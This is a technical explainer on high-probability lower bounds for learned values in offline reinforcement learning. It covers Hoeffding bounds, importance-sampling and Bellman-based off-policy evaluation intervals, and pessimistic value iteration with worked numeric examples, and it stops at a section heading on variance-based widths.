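# High-Probability Lower Bounds on Learned Values at Many Confidence Levels in Offline Reinforcement Learning

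## Values learned from a fixed dataset, and what a probabilistic lower bound says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with making sequences of decisions to earn a reward. In its usual, online form, a program tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions and has to derive a decision rule from a fixed log of past decisions and their results, such as the treatment records of an intensive care unit. Yin, Wang and Wang argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) that most practical problems take this form, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Simulation can rarely replace these experiments when the environment includes people, because accurate simulators of patients,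 students or customers are hard to come by, as Jiang and Xie point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025).

Any fixed dataset has little data on some actions in some situations, and estimates of those actions' values can be badly wrong. One remedy is to replace each estimate with a lower bound, a number that lies below the true value with a stated probability. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) proposed learning lower bounds for every probability at once, so that the degree of caution can be chosen after training.

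### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s (a patient's condition, say), the decision-maker takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The model multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

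Two quantities measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for someone who starts in state s and follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation for someone who first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the value when every later action is optimal, and anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q* in each state. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

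Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E averages over the possible next states. Read as an instruction, the equation is the Bellman backup: take any guess at Q, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each backup multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, a property that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ at 0.9, 44 backups cut the error a hundredfold.

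That calculation requires the transition probabilities, which an offline learner does not have. The learner instead replaces the expectation with averages over a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) that some behaviour policy produced. How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Yin and colleagues review coverage assumptions that differ greatly in strength. A strict one requires the behaviour policy to reach every reachable state and action with positive probability, while a much weaker one requires this only for the states and actions that a single optimal policy would visit. Chen and colleagues quantify the weaker kind as the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data. This ratio is close to 1 when an expert produced the dataset,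 and infinite when the dataset lacks a pair that the optimal policy visits.

### Why the largest estimate is too large

The Bellman backup contains a maximum, and a maximum over noisy estimates is biased upwards even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.55, which is above the true value of 0.5.

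*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that estimation errors of any origin can inflate the maximum estimated value. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have an average square of C > 0, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least sqrt(C/(m − 1)). If the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is one third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. Each backup copies the inflated maximum into the value of the preceding state, so the error spreads to earlier states. Uniform inflation would be harmless because it would preserve the ranking of actions, but in practice the inflation differs between states and actions, and the learner ends up preferring the wrong actions.

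Double Q-learning partly corrects this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, so that an overestimate that leads to an action being chosen does not also enter its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN, the best-known neural-network version, removes only part of the bias because it does not fully separate the two roles. Even full separation cannot supply observations of an action that is missing from the log.

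The bias especially favours rarely tried actions. The typical error of an average over n observations shrinks like 1/√n, so the actions with the fewest observations have the most scattered estimates, which do harm when they land at the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues give an extreme case in which one action has a true mean reward of 1 and appears N − 1 times in the log, while another has a true mean of 0 and appears once. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A learner who picks the action with the higher average picks the worse one at least 7.5 per cent of the time, however large N becomes, because more data on the good action do not improve the estimate of the bad one.

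An online learner that overrates an action will try it, receive a poor reward and lower the estimate. An offline learner can't correct itself this way, so its errors accumulate from one backup to the next, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add that unfamiliar states cause no harm until someone uses the policy, because training evaluates Q only at states in the log. Unfamiliar actions do cause errors during training, because the maximum ranges over all actions, including those that nobody took in that state, and for those a neural network's output is extrapolation. In an experiment that they reproduce, an algorithm trained offline on a simulated running task first improved and then collapsed with further training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. They also cite a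 more successful case, in which a robot learned to grasp objects by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice online still improved it considerably.

### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is a number L, computed from the data, that lies at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong, and a smaller δ gives a lower, safer bound. The confidence level is 1 − δ, so that δ = 0.05 goes with a level of 95 per cent. (Hong and colleagues give the name "confidence level" to δ itself, which invites confusion, since a high level in their sense is a weak assurance.)

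The true value in this definition is fixed but unknown. The dataset varies, so running the behaviour policy again would produce a different log and a different L. For a 95 per cent lower confidence bound, the 95 per cent is how often, over repeated datasets, the procedure gives an L that does not exceed the true value. It is not the probability that the true value exceeds the particular L computed from one dataset. A Bayesian analysis can give a probability of that kind by combining the data with a prior distribution over the possible values.

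For rewards between 0 and 1, the simplest such bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Let μ be the true mean and m̂ the average of n independent rewards. The probability that m̂ exceeds μ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives t = sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and therefore

L = m̂ − sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

lies at or below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Many texts, Jiang and Xie's among them, print ln(2/δ) instead, because they guard against errors in both directions.

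The formula assumes only that the rewards are independent and lie in a known range, and that the count n does not depend on how the rewards turned out. (A behaviour policy that dropped an action after a run of low rewards would violate this last condition.) It ignores how much the rewards vary within their range, which is why Chen and colleagues call it often conservative. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, can give a much tighter bound. Hoeffding's bound can be noticeably loose in small samples. For ten rewards that are each 0 or 1 and average 0.8, it is 0.41 at δ = 0.05, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.49.

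The subtracted term measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks away as more is collected. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcomes, and more data does not reduce it. After a million cases, the success rate of a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time is known almost exactly, but the treatment still fails two patients in five. The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both produce pessimistic-looking numbers with a percentage attached. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The fifth percentile of the reward is 0, however much data there is. The lower confidence bound on the mean reward at δ = 0.05 rises from 0.539 when 400 cases average 0.60 to 0.594 when 40,000 cases do. Hong and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the spread of returns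 and so captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Two actions and one log

The smallest case in which all this matters has a single state and a single decision, so that the value of an action is just its mean reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log contains 400 trials of action A, with an average of 0.60, and 10 trials of action B, with an average of 0.80. Hoeffding's formula gives these lower bounds:

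| δ | Bound for A | Bound for B | Higher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.524 | 0.320 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.539 | 0.413 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.546 | 0.461 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.555 | 0.516 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.614 | B |

A learner who goes by the averages takes B. A learner who goes by the lower bounds takes A at δ = 0.05 and B at δ = 0.5. The choice switches where the two bounds meet. B's average is higher by 0.20, so the bounds are equal when B's deduction is larger than A's by the same amount:

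sqrt(ln(1/δ)) · (1/√20 − 1/√800) = 0.20,

which gives δ ≈ 0.32, with both bounds at about 0.562.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts choosing the action with the highest lower bound with the naive choice of the highest average. If all the bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least its own bound, and no other action has a higher one. Chen and colleagues also limit the regret. With high probability, the chosen action's value falls short of the best action's by no more than twice the amount subtracted from the best action's average to get its lower bound. The regret is therefore small whenever the log covers the best action well, even if it covers the others poorly.

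Each bound in the table can fail with probability up to δ, so the condition "if all the bounds hold" may fail with a higher probability. At δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong may reach 0.10. To keep this joint chance to 0.05, the learner uses δ = 0.025 for each action, which lowers the bounds to 0.532 and 0.371. With this correction, the switch from A to B comes at a joint δ of about 0.65.

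The theory supports caution less strongly than its popularity suggests. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied rules that add α/√n to each action's average and choose the action with the largest result. A negative α gives the lower-bound rule, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours the least-tried actions. For a given set of trial counts, and with α within a suitable range, all of these rules have nearly the best possible worst case, but none is best on every problem. The cautious rule does well when the log covers at least one good action thoroughly, and the optimistic rule does well when the log covers all the bad ones. With many actions, the first condition is far easier to meet, which is a real argument for caution. With only two, Xiao and colleagues find that each rule has an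 equal chance of being the better one. A is therefore the right answer for someone who wants strong assurance of a decent reward, with δ expressing how strong, but the mathematics doesn't make it the right answer for everyone.

In Hoeffding's formula, each δ corresponds to one value of α, about −1.22 for δ = 0.05 and −0.59 for δ = 0.5, but designers of offline algorithms commonly tune a coefficient of this sort without attaching a δ to it. Fixing the coefficient before training keeps one row of the table and discards the others. The row for δ = 0.05 alone doesn't show that B overtakes A at δ = 0.32. Two actions can also have the same bound at one δ and different bounds at others. An action with 10 trials and an average of 0.926 has the same bound as A at δ = 0.05, 0.539. At δ = 0.5 its bound is 0.740 against A's 0.571, and at δ = 0.01 it is 0.446 against 0.524. The full curve over δ distinguishes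 a well-measured, mediocre action from a promising one with few trials, although the guarantee at each point of the curve holds only for a δ fixed before anyone looks at the data.

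## Bounding the value of one given policy

In the two-action example, each action was a complete decision, so the log contained a direct record of its rewards. A policy that acts over many steps usually has no such record, because nobody may have followed it from start to finish. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of such a policy from trajectories (complete sequences of states, actions and rewards) that another policy produced. A hospital might use it to estimate the effect of a proposed dosing rule from the records of doctors who dosed differently. The bound applies to a single number, the policy's expected return from the usual starting states, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards along one trajectory.

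### Reweighting logged trajectories

Importance sampling gives more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Let b be the behaviour policy and π the target policy, the one to evaluate. A trajectory of T steps receives the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)],

and the estimate of π's value is the average of w times the return R over the log.

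This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated logs. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so w equals P_π(τ)/P_b(τ). Averaging wR over trajectories from b therefore gives

Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ)/P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · R(τ),

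which is the value of π. The calculation needs b's action probabilities but no model of the environment. It also needs b to take, at least sometimes, every action that π might take. If b never takes some of them, the estimate misses part of π's return. With non-negative returns it is then too low on average, so a lower bound computed from it still holds, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove.

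The weighted returns of separate trajectories are independent and have π's value as their expected value, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. If M is the largest value a weighted return can take, the lower bound is the sample average minus M · sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

M can be very large. Suppose that b chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 10 steps, that π always chooses the same one, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A trajectory that matches π at every step has weight 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other trajectory has weight 0. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 1,024 · sqrt(3.0/2,000), or about 40, from an estimate of a value between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the deduction to 0.1 would take about 157 million trajectories from b, whereas 1,000 trajectories from π itself would give a deduction of 0.04.

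A better inequality would help only a little here, because a log of 1,000 trajectories contains about one match on average, and 38 per cent of such logs contain none. If every matching trajectory returns 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 1, which is as large as the range of possible values. Each further step doubles the largest weight and halves the share of matching trajectories, a problem known as the curse of horizon.

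### Truncation

Weights are often far less extreme than their theoretical maximum, and a bound can exploit this. The empirical Bernstein inequality replaces most of the dependence on M with the sample variance V of the weighted returns:

L = average − sqrt( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

M now shrinks with n instead of √n. In the ten-step example the last term alone is still 8.8.

Thomas and colleagues replaced M in the formula with a threshold c, reducing every weighted return above c to c before applying the inequality. Truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. A tight bound needs a c small enough to keep the last term small but large enough to discard little of the return. The proof requires that c not depend on the data it is applied to, so they chose c using a twentieth of the log and computed the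 bound from the rest.

They compared four inequalities on 100,000 trajectories, each cut to 20 steps, from mountain car, a standard simulated control task. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, although the largest possible exceeded a billion.

| Inequality | Lower bound at δ = 0.05 | Range that it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Bernstein | 0.154 | Chosen threshold, best near 100 |
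| Anderson | 0.055 | Largest observed value |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Largest possible value, divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Largest possible value, divided by √n |

Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of observed values, but it applies only when a single behaviour policy produced all the trajectories. The truncated bound also applies when several policies produced them.

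The other test used a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's website data. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy reached 0.077, just above the old policy's value, and with 5 million it reached 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital can't. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the same problem in robotics, where exact bounds of this kind need more data than anyone can gather.

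### Student's t and the bootstrap

If their assumptions hold, all four inequalities in the table fail with probability at most δ at any sample size. Two approximate methods give tighter bounds by assuming more. Student's t bound subtracts t · s/√n from the average, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a quantile that depends on δ and n. It treats the average as normally distributed, which becomes reasonable as n grows. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the log with replacement, computes the average of each, and uses a low quantile of those averages as the bound. The usual version, BCa, corrects for bias and skewness.

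Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested these methods at δ = 0.05 on samples of 20 to 2,000 values drawn from a skewed gamma distribution, with 100,000 repetitions. The truncated bound never failed, so it was much lower than necessary. The t bound's failure rate was below 5 per cent in small samples and approached 5 per cent in large ones. The bootstrap bound's failure rate was near 5 per cent at all sample sizes.

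These results make the approximate methods look better than they would in harder cases, because a long upper tail is easy for a lower bound. A log that misses the rare large returns gives an average that is too low, and an underestimate does not make a lower bound fail. The bound is more likely to be too high when a policy usually succeeds but occasionally fails badly. Suppose that a policy's return is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, so that its true value is 0.99, and that the log contains 50 trajectories from the policy itself. In 60 per cent of such logs there are no failures. The sample standard deviation is then 0 and every bootstrap sample averages 1, so both methods give a lower bound of 1, which is above the true value. Their failure rate is therefore at least 60 per cent, compared with the stated 5 per cent. Hoeffding's bound for a log with no failures is 0.83.

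### Self-normalised weights

The self-normalised estimate divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the ten-step example, it is the average return of the matching trajectories. It always stays within the range of the returns and usually varies much less than the ordinary estimate, but it has a bias that shrinks toward zero as the log grows. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², indicates roughly how many trajectories from π would be as informative as the log. In the example, it equals the number of matching trajectories.

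The bias and the shared denominator make a finite-sample bound harder to prove. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) proved one for problems with a single decision per case, where exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. They subtract an allowance for the variability of the weights from the estimate, multiply the result by a factor of at most 1 to allow for bias, and then subtract a term for the randomness of the cases. Anyone who knows b can compute the allowance and the factor by simulating b's choices on the logged cases. Their first proof mishandled the bias, and they later corrected it.

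In their main test, 10,000 records had an effective sample size of 655. The bound lay below the true value in all 100 repetitions at every δ they tried, so it too was conservative, but it was tighter than three rival bounds for δ up to 0.1. With 5,000 records and three candidate policies, picking the policy with the highest lower bound earned an average reward of 1.000 on fresh data, compared with 0.896 for picking by a standard point estimate. They leave extending the bound to sequences of decisions for future work.

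### Intervals from the Bellman equation

The curse of horizon comes from multiplying ratios along a trajectory. The Bellman equation avoids the multiplication, because it links each step only to the next. For a fixed policy it reads

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ],

where π chooses a′, so there is no maximum. For any candidate function q, each logged transition gives a residual, r + γq(s′, a′) − q(s, a). If q is the true Q^π, the residuals average zero at every state and action. The behaviour policy's probabilities do not enter, so the log may mix data from several unknown policies.

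Averaging the squared residuals would be a poor test of q, because random rewards and transitions make the squares positive even for the true function. The kernel Bellman loss instead multiplies the residuals of pairs of transitions:

loss(q) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · residualᵢ · residualⱼ.

Here x is a state-action pair, and K measures the similarity of two such pairs, near 1 when they are close and near 0 when they are far apart. For the true function, the residuals are only noise, so their products largely cancel. A wrong candidate's residuals tend to have the same sign at neighbouring points, so their products add up.

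Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turned this loss into an interval in three steps. A concentration inequality gives a threshold that the loss of the true Q^π exceeds with probability at most δ. The method then searches a chosen class of functions for all those whose loss is below the threshold. Finally, it reports the lowest and highest starting value among them. When the true function is in the class and passes the threshold, it is among the candidates, so the lowest reported value cannot be above the true one. (Their guarantee is 1 − 2δ, because they also estimate the average over starting states by sampling, which can fail separately.)

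Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, tightened the threshold. On the scale of the square root of the loss, it is now

ε = sqrt( 2c ln(2/δ) / n ),

where c is an upper limit on the squared residual of Q^π times K(x, x). Halving this threshold takes 4 times as much data, where the earlier one needed 16 times. The proof also drops the requirement of independent data. Each reward and next state must follow the environment's probabilities given the current state and action, but the choice of action may depend on everything that happened before. A behaviour policy that abandons an action after a run of low rewards is therefore allowed, though it would invalidate the simple Hoeffding bound.

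With 5,000 transitions from a simulated pendulum, the share of intervals that missed the true value stayed near zero even for large δ, so the intervals were safe but far from calibrated. The 2021 paper attributes this partly to worst-case reasoning and cautious constants. The same experiments included a bootstrap of fitted Q evaluation, which estimates Q^π by repeated regression on the Bellman equation. The bootstrap intervals were narrower, but at δ = 0.1 they missed the true value far more than 10 per cent of the time, and in one environment they missed in every trial.

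CoinDICE (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) aims for calibration instead. Its interval runs from the smallest to the largest value the policy takes under any reweighting of the logged transitions that stays close to equal weights. The permitted distance comes from a chi-squared quantile (3.84 for a two-sided interval at δ = 0.05) divided by n. The procedure resembles a bootstrap but needs two optimisations instead of thousands of resamples. Its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, approaches 1 − δ as the log grows. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but they found it conservative and used the asymptotic one in their experiments.

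Across 200 simulated logs of a two-action problem, coverage was close to the intended level and the intervals were narrower than those from empirical Bernstein, Student's t and the bootstrap. The advantage persisted in two small sequential tasks. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm for which the method used a neural network, coverage fell short, probably because the optimisation did not reach its optimum. Even this test was lenient, because Dai and colleagues measured coverage against the median of many networks trained on the logged data, which leaves out any error that the networks share. Kuzborskij and colleagues found a related weakness in an earlier interval for single decisions that also uses empirical likelihood. Its lower bound was close to the true value on average, but its failure rate exceeded δ when δ was small, as a cautious user would want it to be set.

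### When the true value function is outside the class

Every interval computed by searching over value functions needs a restricted class of functions. Without one, a function can fit all the logged transitions and take any value at an unlogged starting state, so the interval becomes infinite. Feng and colleagues prove this in the 2021 paper and show that, as a consequence, data cannot confirm that the class contains Q^π, because functions outside it may fit the log equally well. Data can still refute this assumption when no function in the class has a loss below the threshold. This test rejects a correct class with probability at most δ.

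A one-step example shows how the bound can fail without warning. Half of all cases start in state 1, where π earns 0.8 on average, and half in state 2, where it earns 0, so its value is 0.4. The log contains only state 1. If the class allows any values between 0 and 1, a very large log gives an interval from 0.4 to 0.9, which is wide but contains the true value. If the class contains only functions with the same value in both states, the interval shrinks toward 0.8, twice the true value, even though the fit to the log is perfect. More data makes this bound worse, and the error does not depend on δ, so narrowness alone is poor evidence of a good interval. In practice, the class is often a set of weighted sums of chosen features. Feng and colleagues obtained tighter intervals in their 2020 experiments by using fewer features, but noted that this raises the risk of excluding Q^π.

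Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, offer partial protection by using two classes. One contains candidates q for the value function. The other contains candidates w for the ratio between how often π visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and how often the pair appears in the data. This ratio involves no product over time steps. They combine the two in

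L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + E[ w(s, a) · (r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a)) ],

where s₀ is the starting state, E averages over the data, and q(s, π) is the value of q at π's action in s. This expression equals π's value if q is correct, whatever w is, and also if w is correct, whatever q is. Taking the lowest result over q and then the highest over w gives one end of the interval, and reversing the two operations on w and q gives the other. For convex classes, the interval contains the true value if either class contains the right function, and its length reflects the error in the other. Which of the two ends comes out lower even indicates which class is at fault.

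The protection fails if both classes are wrong, and Jiang and Huang leave open whether any interval can avoid this. When π visits pairs that the data lack, no correct w exists, so the protection depends entirely on the value class. Their derivation assumes unlimited data, so the basic interval contains no δ and measures only the error from the choice of classes. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, the interval often missed the true value in small samples. Bootstrapping raised its observed coverage to 100 per cent and made it moderately longer.

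### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction needs no class of value functions, but it bounds the return of a single new trajectory rather than the policy's expected return. Given 99 returns from a policy, the next return is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore falls below the fifth-smallest of the 99 with probability at most 0.05, whatever the distribution of returns. When the trajectories come from another policy, the method can weight them by the same ratios as importance sampling, but long horizons then become a problem again.

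A conformal bound is a bound on the return of one future trajectory. It therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty and, like the fifth percentile of a treatment's reward, need not approach the policy's value as the log grows. It suits someone who cares about the next patient's outcome, but it does not show whether one policy is better than another on average.

### Computing the bound for another δ

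All these methods that give a probability take δ as an input and return a bound for that δ alone. The work needed to change δ varies. For a fixed threshold c, the truncated bound is a formula in δ, which Thomas and colleagues also solve in reverse to find the confidence level for any proposed lower bound. They plotted the whole curve for the advertising policy, showing how confidently each degree of loss can be ruled out. But the best c depends on δ, so a single c does not give the tightest bound everywhere on the curve. A bootstrap can use another percentile of the same resamples, while the kernel intervals and CoinDICE need a new threshold and a new optimisation. Kuzborskij and colleagues' theorem covers only δ up to about 0.27, so it gives no bounds at confidence levels below about 73%.

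Changing the policy takes more computation, because the weights, the residuals and the search all depend on π. The 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues lists, as an open problem, bounding the values of many policies and starting distributions at once without solving a separate optimisation for each. This problem arises at every update when a learner improves its policy during training. Such a learner also needs values for individual states and actions, in addition to one for the whole policy.

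## Carrying a lower bound through the Bellman backup

A learner that improves its policy during training needs a lower bound for every state and action, and each update changes the policy. Pessimistic value iteration handles this by subtracting an allowance for error in each Bellman backup, so every value it passes from one state to another is already a lower bound.

Working one step at a time also avoids the curse of horizon. If the ten-step example from off-policy evaluation has only one state, as in a similar case that Jiang and Xie describe, only about one of its 1,000 trajectories matches the target policy at every step, but together they contain about 5,000 trials of each action.

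### The penalised backup

Suppose that there are S states and A actions, both finite, and that the log contains N(s, a) transitions from the pair (s, a). For any guess V at the state values, the estimated backup is

B̂V(s, a) = the average of r + γV(s′) over the N(s, a) logged transitions from (s, a).

Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), which starts with V̂ = 0 everywhere and repeats two steps:

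1. For every pair, set Q̂(s, a) = max{ B̂V̂(s, a) − b(s, a, δ), 0 }.
2. For every state, set V̂(s) to the largest Q̂(s, a) over the actions a.

The learned policy π̂ then takes the action with the largest Q̂ in each state. The deduction b(s, a, δ), called the width, depends on how often the pair appears in the log. Rewards are not negative, so 0 is always a safe lower bound, and a pair missing from the log gets 0. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final values by γ. When γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, 66 rounds bring every value to within 0.01 of its final value.

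Hoeffding's inequality supplies a suitable width. Each sampled r + γV(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the width is

b(s, a, δ) = (1/(1 − γ)) · sqrt( ln(SA/δ) / (2N(s, a)) ).

The factor SA inside the logarithm comes from dividing δ equally among the SA averages, as the two-action example did with its two bounds. This correction is called a union bound.

### A worked example

Take 10 states with 2 actions each, which makes 20 pairs, with 400 logged transitions from every pair, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The width is

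10 · sqrt( ln(20/0.05) / 800 ) ≈ 0.87.

The backup subtracts 0.87 at every step, and the deductions from later steps carry back to earlier states with discounting. They total 0.87 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) ≈ 8.7, while values run only from 0 to 10. A state with a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 but gets a learned value of 1.3, and one with a reward of 0.8 at every step is worth 8 but gets 0. Reducing the total deduction to 1 would take about 30,000 transitions from each pair.

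The union bound accounts for little of this. Without it, the width would be 0.61. With a million pairs instead of 20, each still with 400 transitions, the width would be 1.45. The horizon matters far more because the total deduction includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once from the range of the values and once from the accumulation. At γ = 0.99 and the same counts, the total deduction is about 865, although the values span a range of only 100.

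However, the union bound makes the width less sensitive to δ. For a single average, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the width by about half. In the example, the same change cuts it by only 22 per cent, from 0.87 to 0.68, because the factor of 20 keeps ln(20/δ) large even at δ = 0.5. This limits how much a learned value conditioned on δ could vary with δ if it followed the formula exactly.

Because every pair here has the same count, the algorithm lowers every value by the same 8.7. Except where values are clipped at 0, this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Pessimism changes the policy only where counts differ. A learner can benefit from the resulting ranking even when the learned values are too low to certify anything.

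### Why the learned values lie below Q*

Let V* be the optimal state values. The true Bellman backup of V* is Q*, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

B̂V*(s, a) − b(s, a, δ) ≤ Q*(s, a) for every pair (s, a).

Whenever this holds, Q̂ ≤ Q* after every round, by induction. At the start V̂ = 0, which cannot exceed V*. Suppose that V̂ ≤ V* after some round. B̂ takes averages, and replacing V̂ by the larger V* can only raise an average, so

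B̂V̂(s, a) − b(s, a, δ) ≤ B̂V*(s, a) − b(s, a, δ) ≤ Q*(s, a).

Clipping at 0 preserves the lower bound because Q* is nonnegative. The new Q̂ is therefore at most Q*, its maximum over actions is at most V*, and the same argument applies to the next round.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality only at V*. Although V* is unknown, it is a fixed function that does not depend on the log, so the sampled values r + γV*(s′) from one pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learned V̂ changes from round to round and depends on the whole log, but the proof does not depend on how accurate B̂V̂ is. One event of probability 1 − δ covers all pairs and any number of rounds.

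### Why the learned policy needs a stronger argument

A lower bound on Q* can exceed the learned policy's return, because Q* assumes optimal actions at every later step. Suppose an action in state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, where action c gives a reward of 0.2, action d gives 1, and the process ends after either. With γ = 0.9, the action in state 1 has a Q* of 0.9. Suppose also that the learned values are 0.8 for that action, 0.1 for c and 0 for d, all below Q*. The learned policy takes c in state 2, so the return from the first action is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, below its learned value of 0.8.

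Pessimistic value iteration would not produce these numbers unless its backup was badly wrong, since it computes the value of the first action from the learned value of state 2. To turn this into a guarantee, the width must cover the error of the backup at V̂ itself:

B̂V̂(s, a) − b(s, a, δ) ≤ the true backup of V̂ at (s, a), for every pair.

If this holds once the algorithm has converged, V̂(s) is at most the expected value of following π̂ for one step and then collecting V̂ at the next state. Applying the same inequality at each later state shows, by induction, that V̂(s) is at most the expected value of following π̂ for any number of steps k and then collecting V̂. The final V̂ is weighted by γ^k, which goes to zero as k grows, leaving only the value of π̂. Hence V̂ ≤ V^π̂ in every state. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by showing that the shortfall cannot be positive at the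 pair where the policy's value would fall furthest below the learned one.

The difficulty is that V̂ comes from the same log as B̂. If transitions from a pair land too often in good states by chance, the learned value of that pair rises. When the process can return to the pair, the values of the states that lead back to it rise as well, including those where its own transitions land. V̂ is then partly fitted to the errors of the averages that use it, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function no longer applies. (If states never recur and the transitions are independent, the learned values of later states depend only on later data, and the problem disappears.)

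There are several ways to deal with this dependence, and they differ greatly in cost:

- A covering argument requires the inequality to hold for every function on a fine grid, so that it also holds, with a small allowance for rounding, for whichever V̂ emerges. With 100 possible values in each of 10 states, the grid contains 100¹⁰ functions.
- Sample splitting gives every round its own part of the log, so that the current V̂ is independent of the data in the next backup. Chen and colleagues note that the 2021 analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used fresh samples in this way and needed more data as a result.
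- A leave-one-out argument, which Chen and colleagues use, replaces one state s by an artificial state that never ends and pays a constant u at every step. The altered problem uses no transitions from s, yet for the right u it has exactly the same learned values V̂. The only thing about V̂ that still depends on the data from s is the single number u, so a grid over u is enough.

The worked example shows the difference in the one-step width at δ = 0.05, leaving out the rounding allowances:

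| What the inequality must cover | Transitions per average | One-step width |
|---|---|---|
| V* alone | 400 | 0.87 |
| V̂, by leave-one-out with 1,000 values of u | 400 | 1.27 |
| V̂, by a grid of 100¹⁰ functions | 400 | 2.55 |
| V̂, by splitting the log over 66 rounds | 6 | 9.2 |

Any width above 1 makes every learned value in this example 0, because no reward exceeds 1. With 400 transitions per pair, the algorithm can therefore give a non-trivial lower bound on Q*, but none of these arguments gives a non-trivial bound on its own policy's return. A user who needs a bound on that return could hold back part of the log and evaluate the finished policy on it, as with any other given policy.

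### Widths that use the variance

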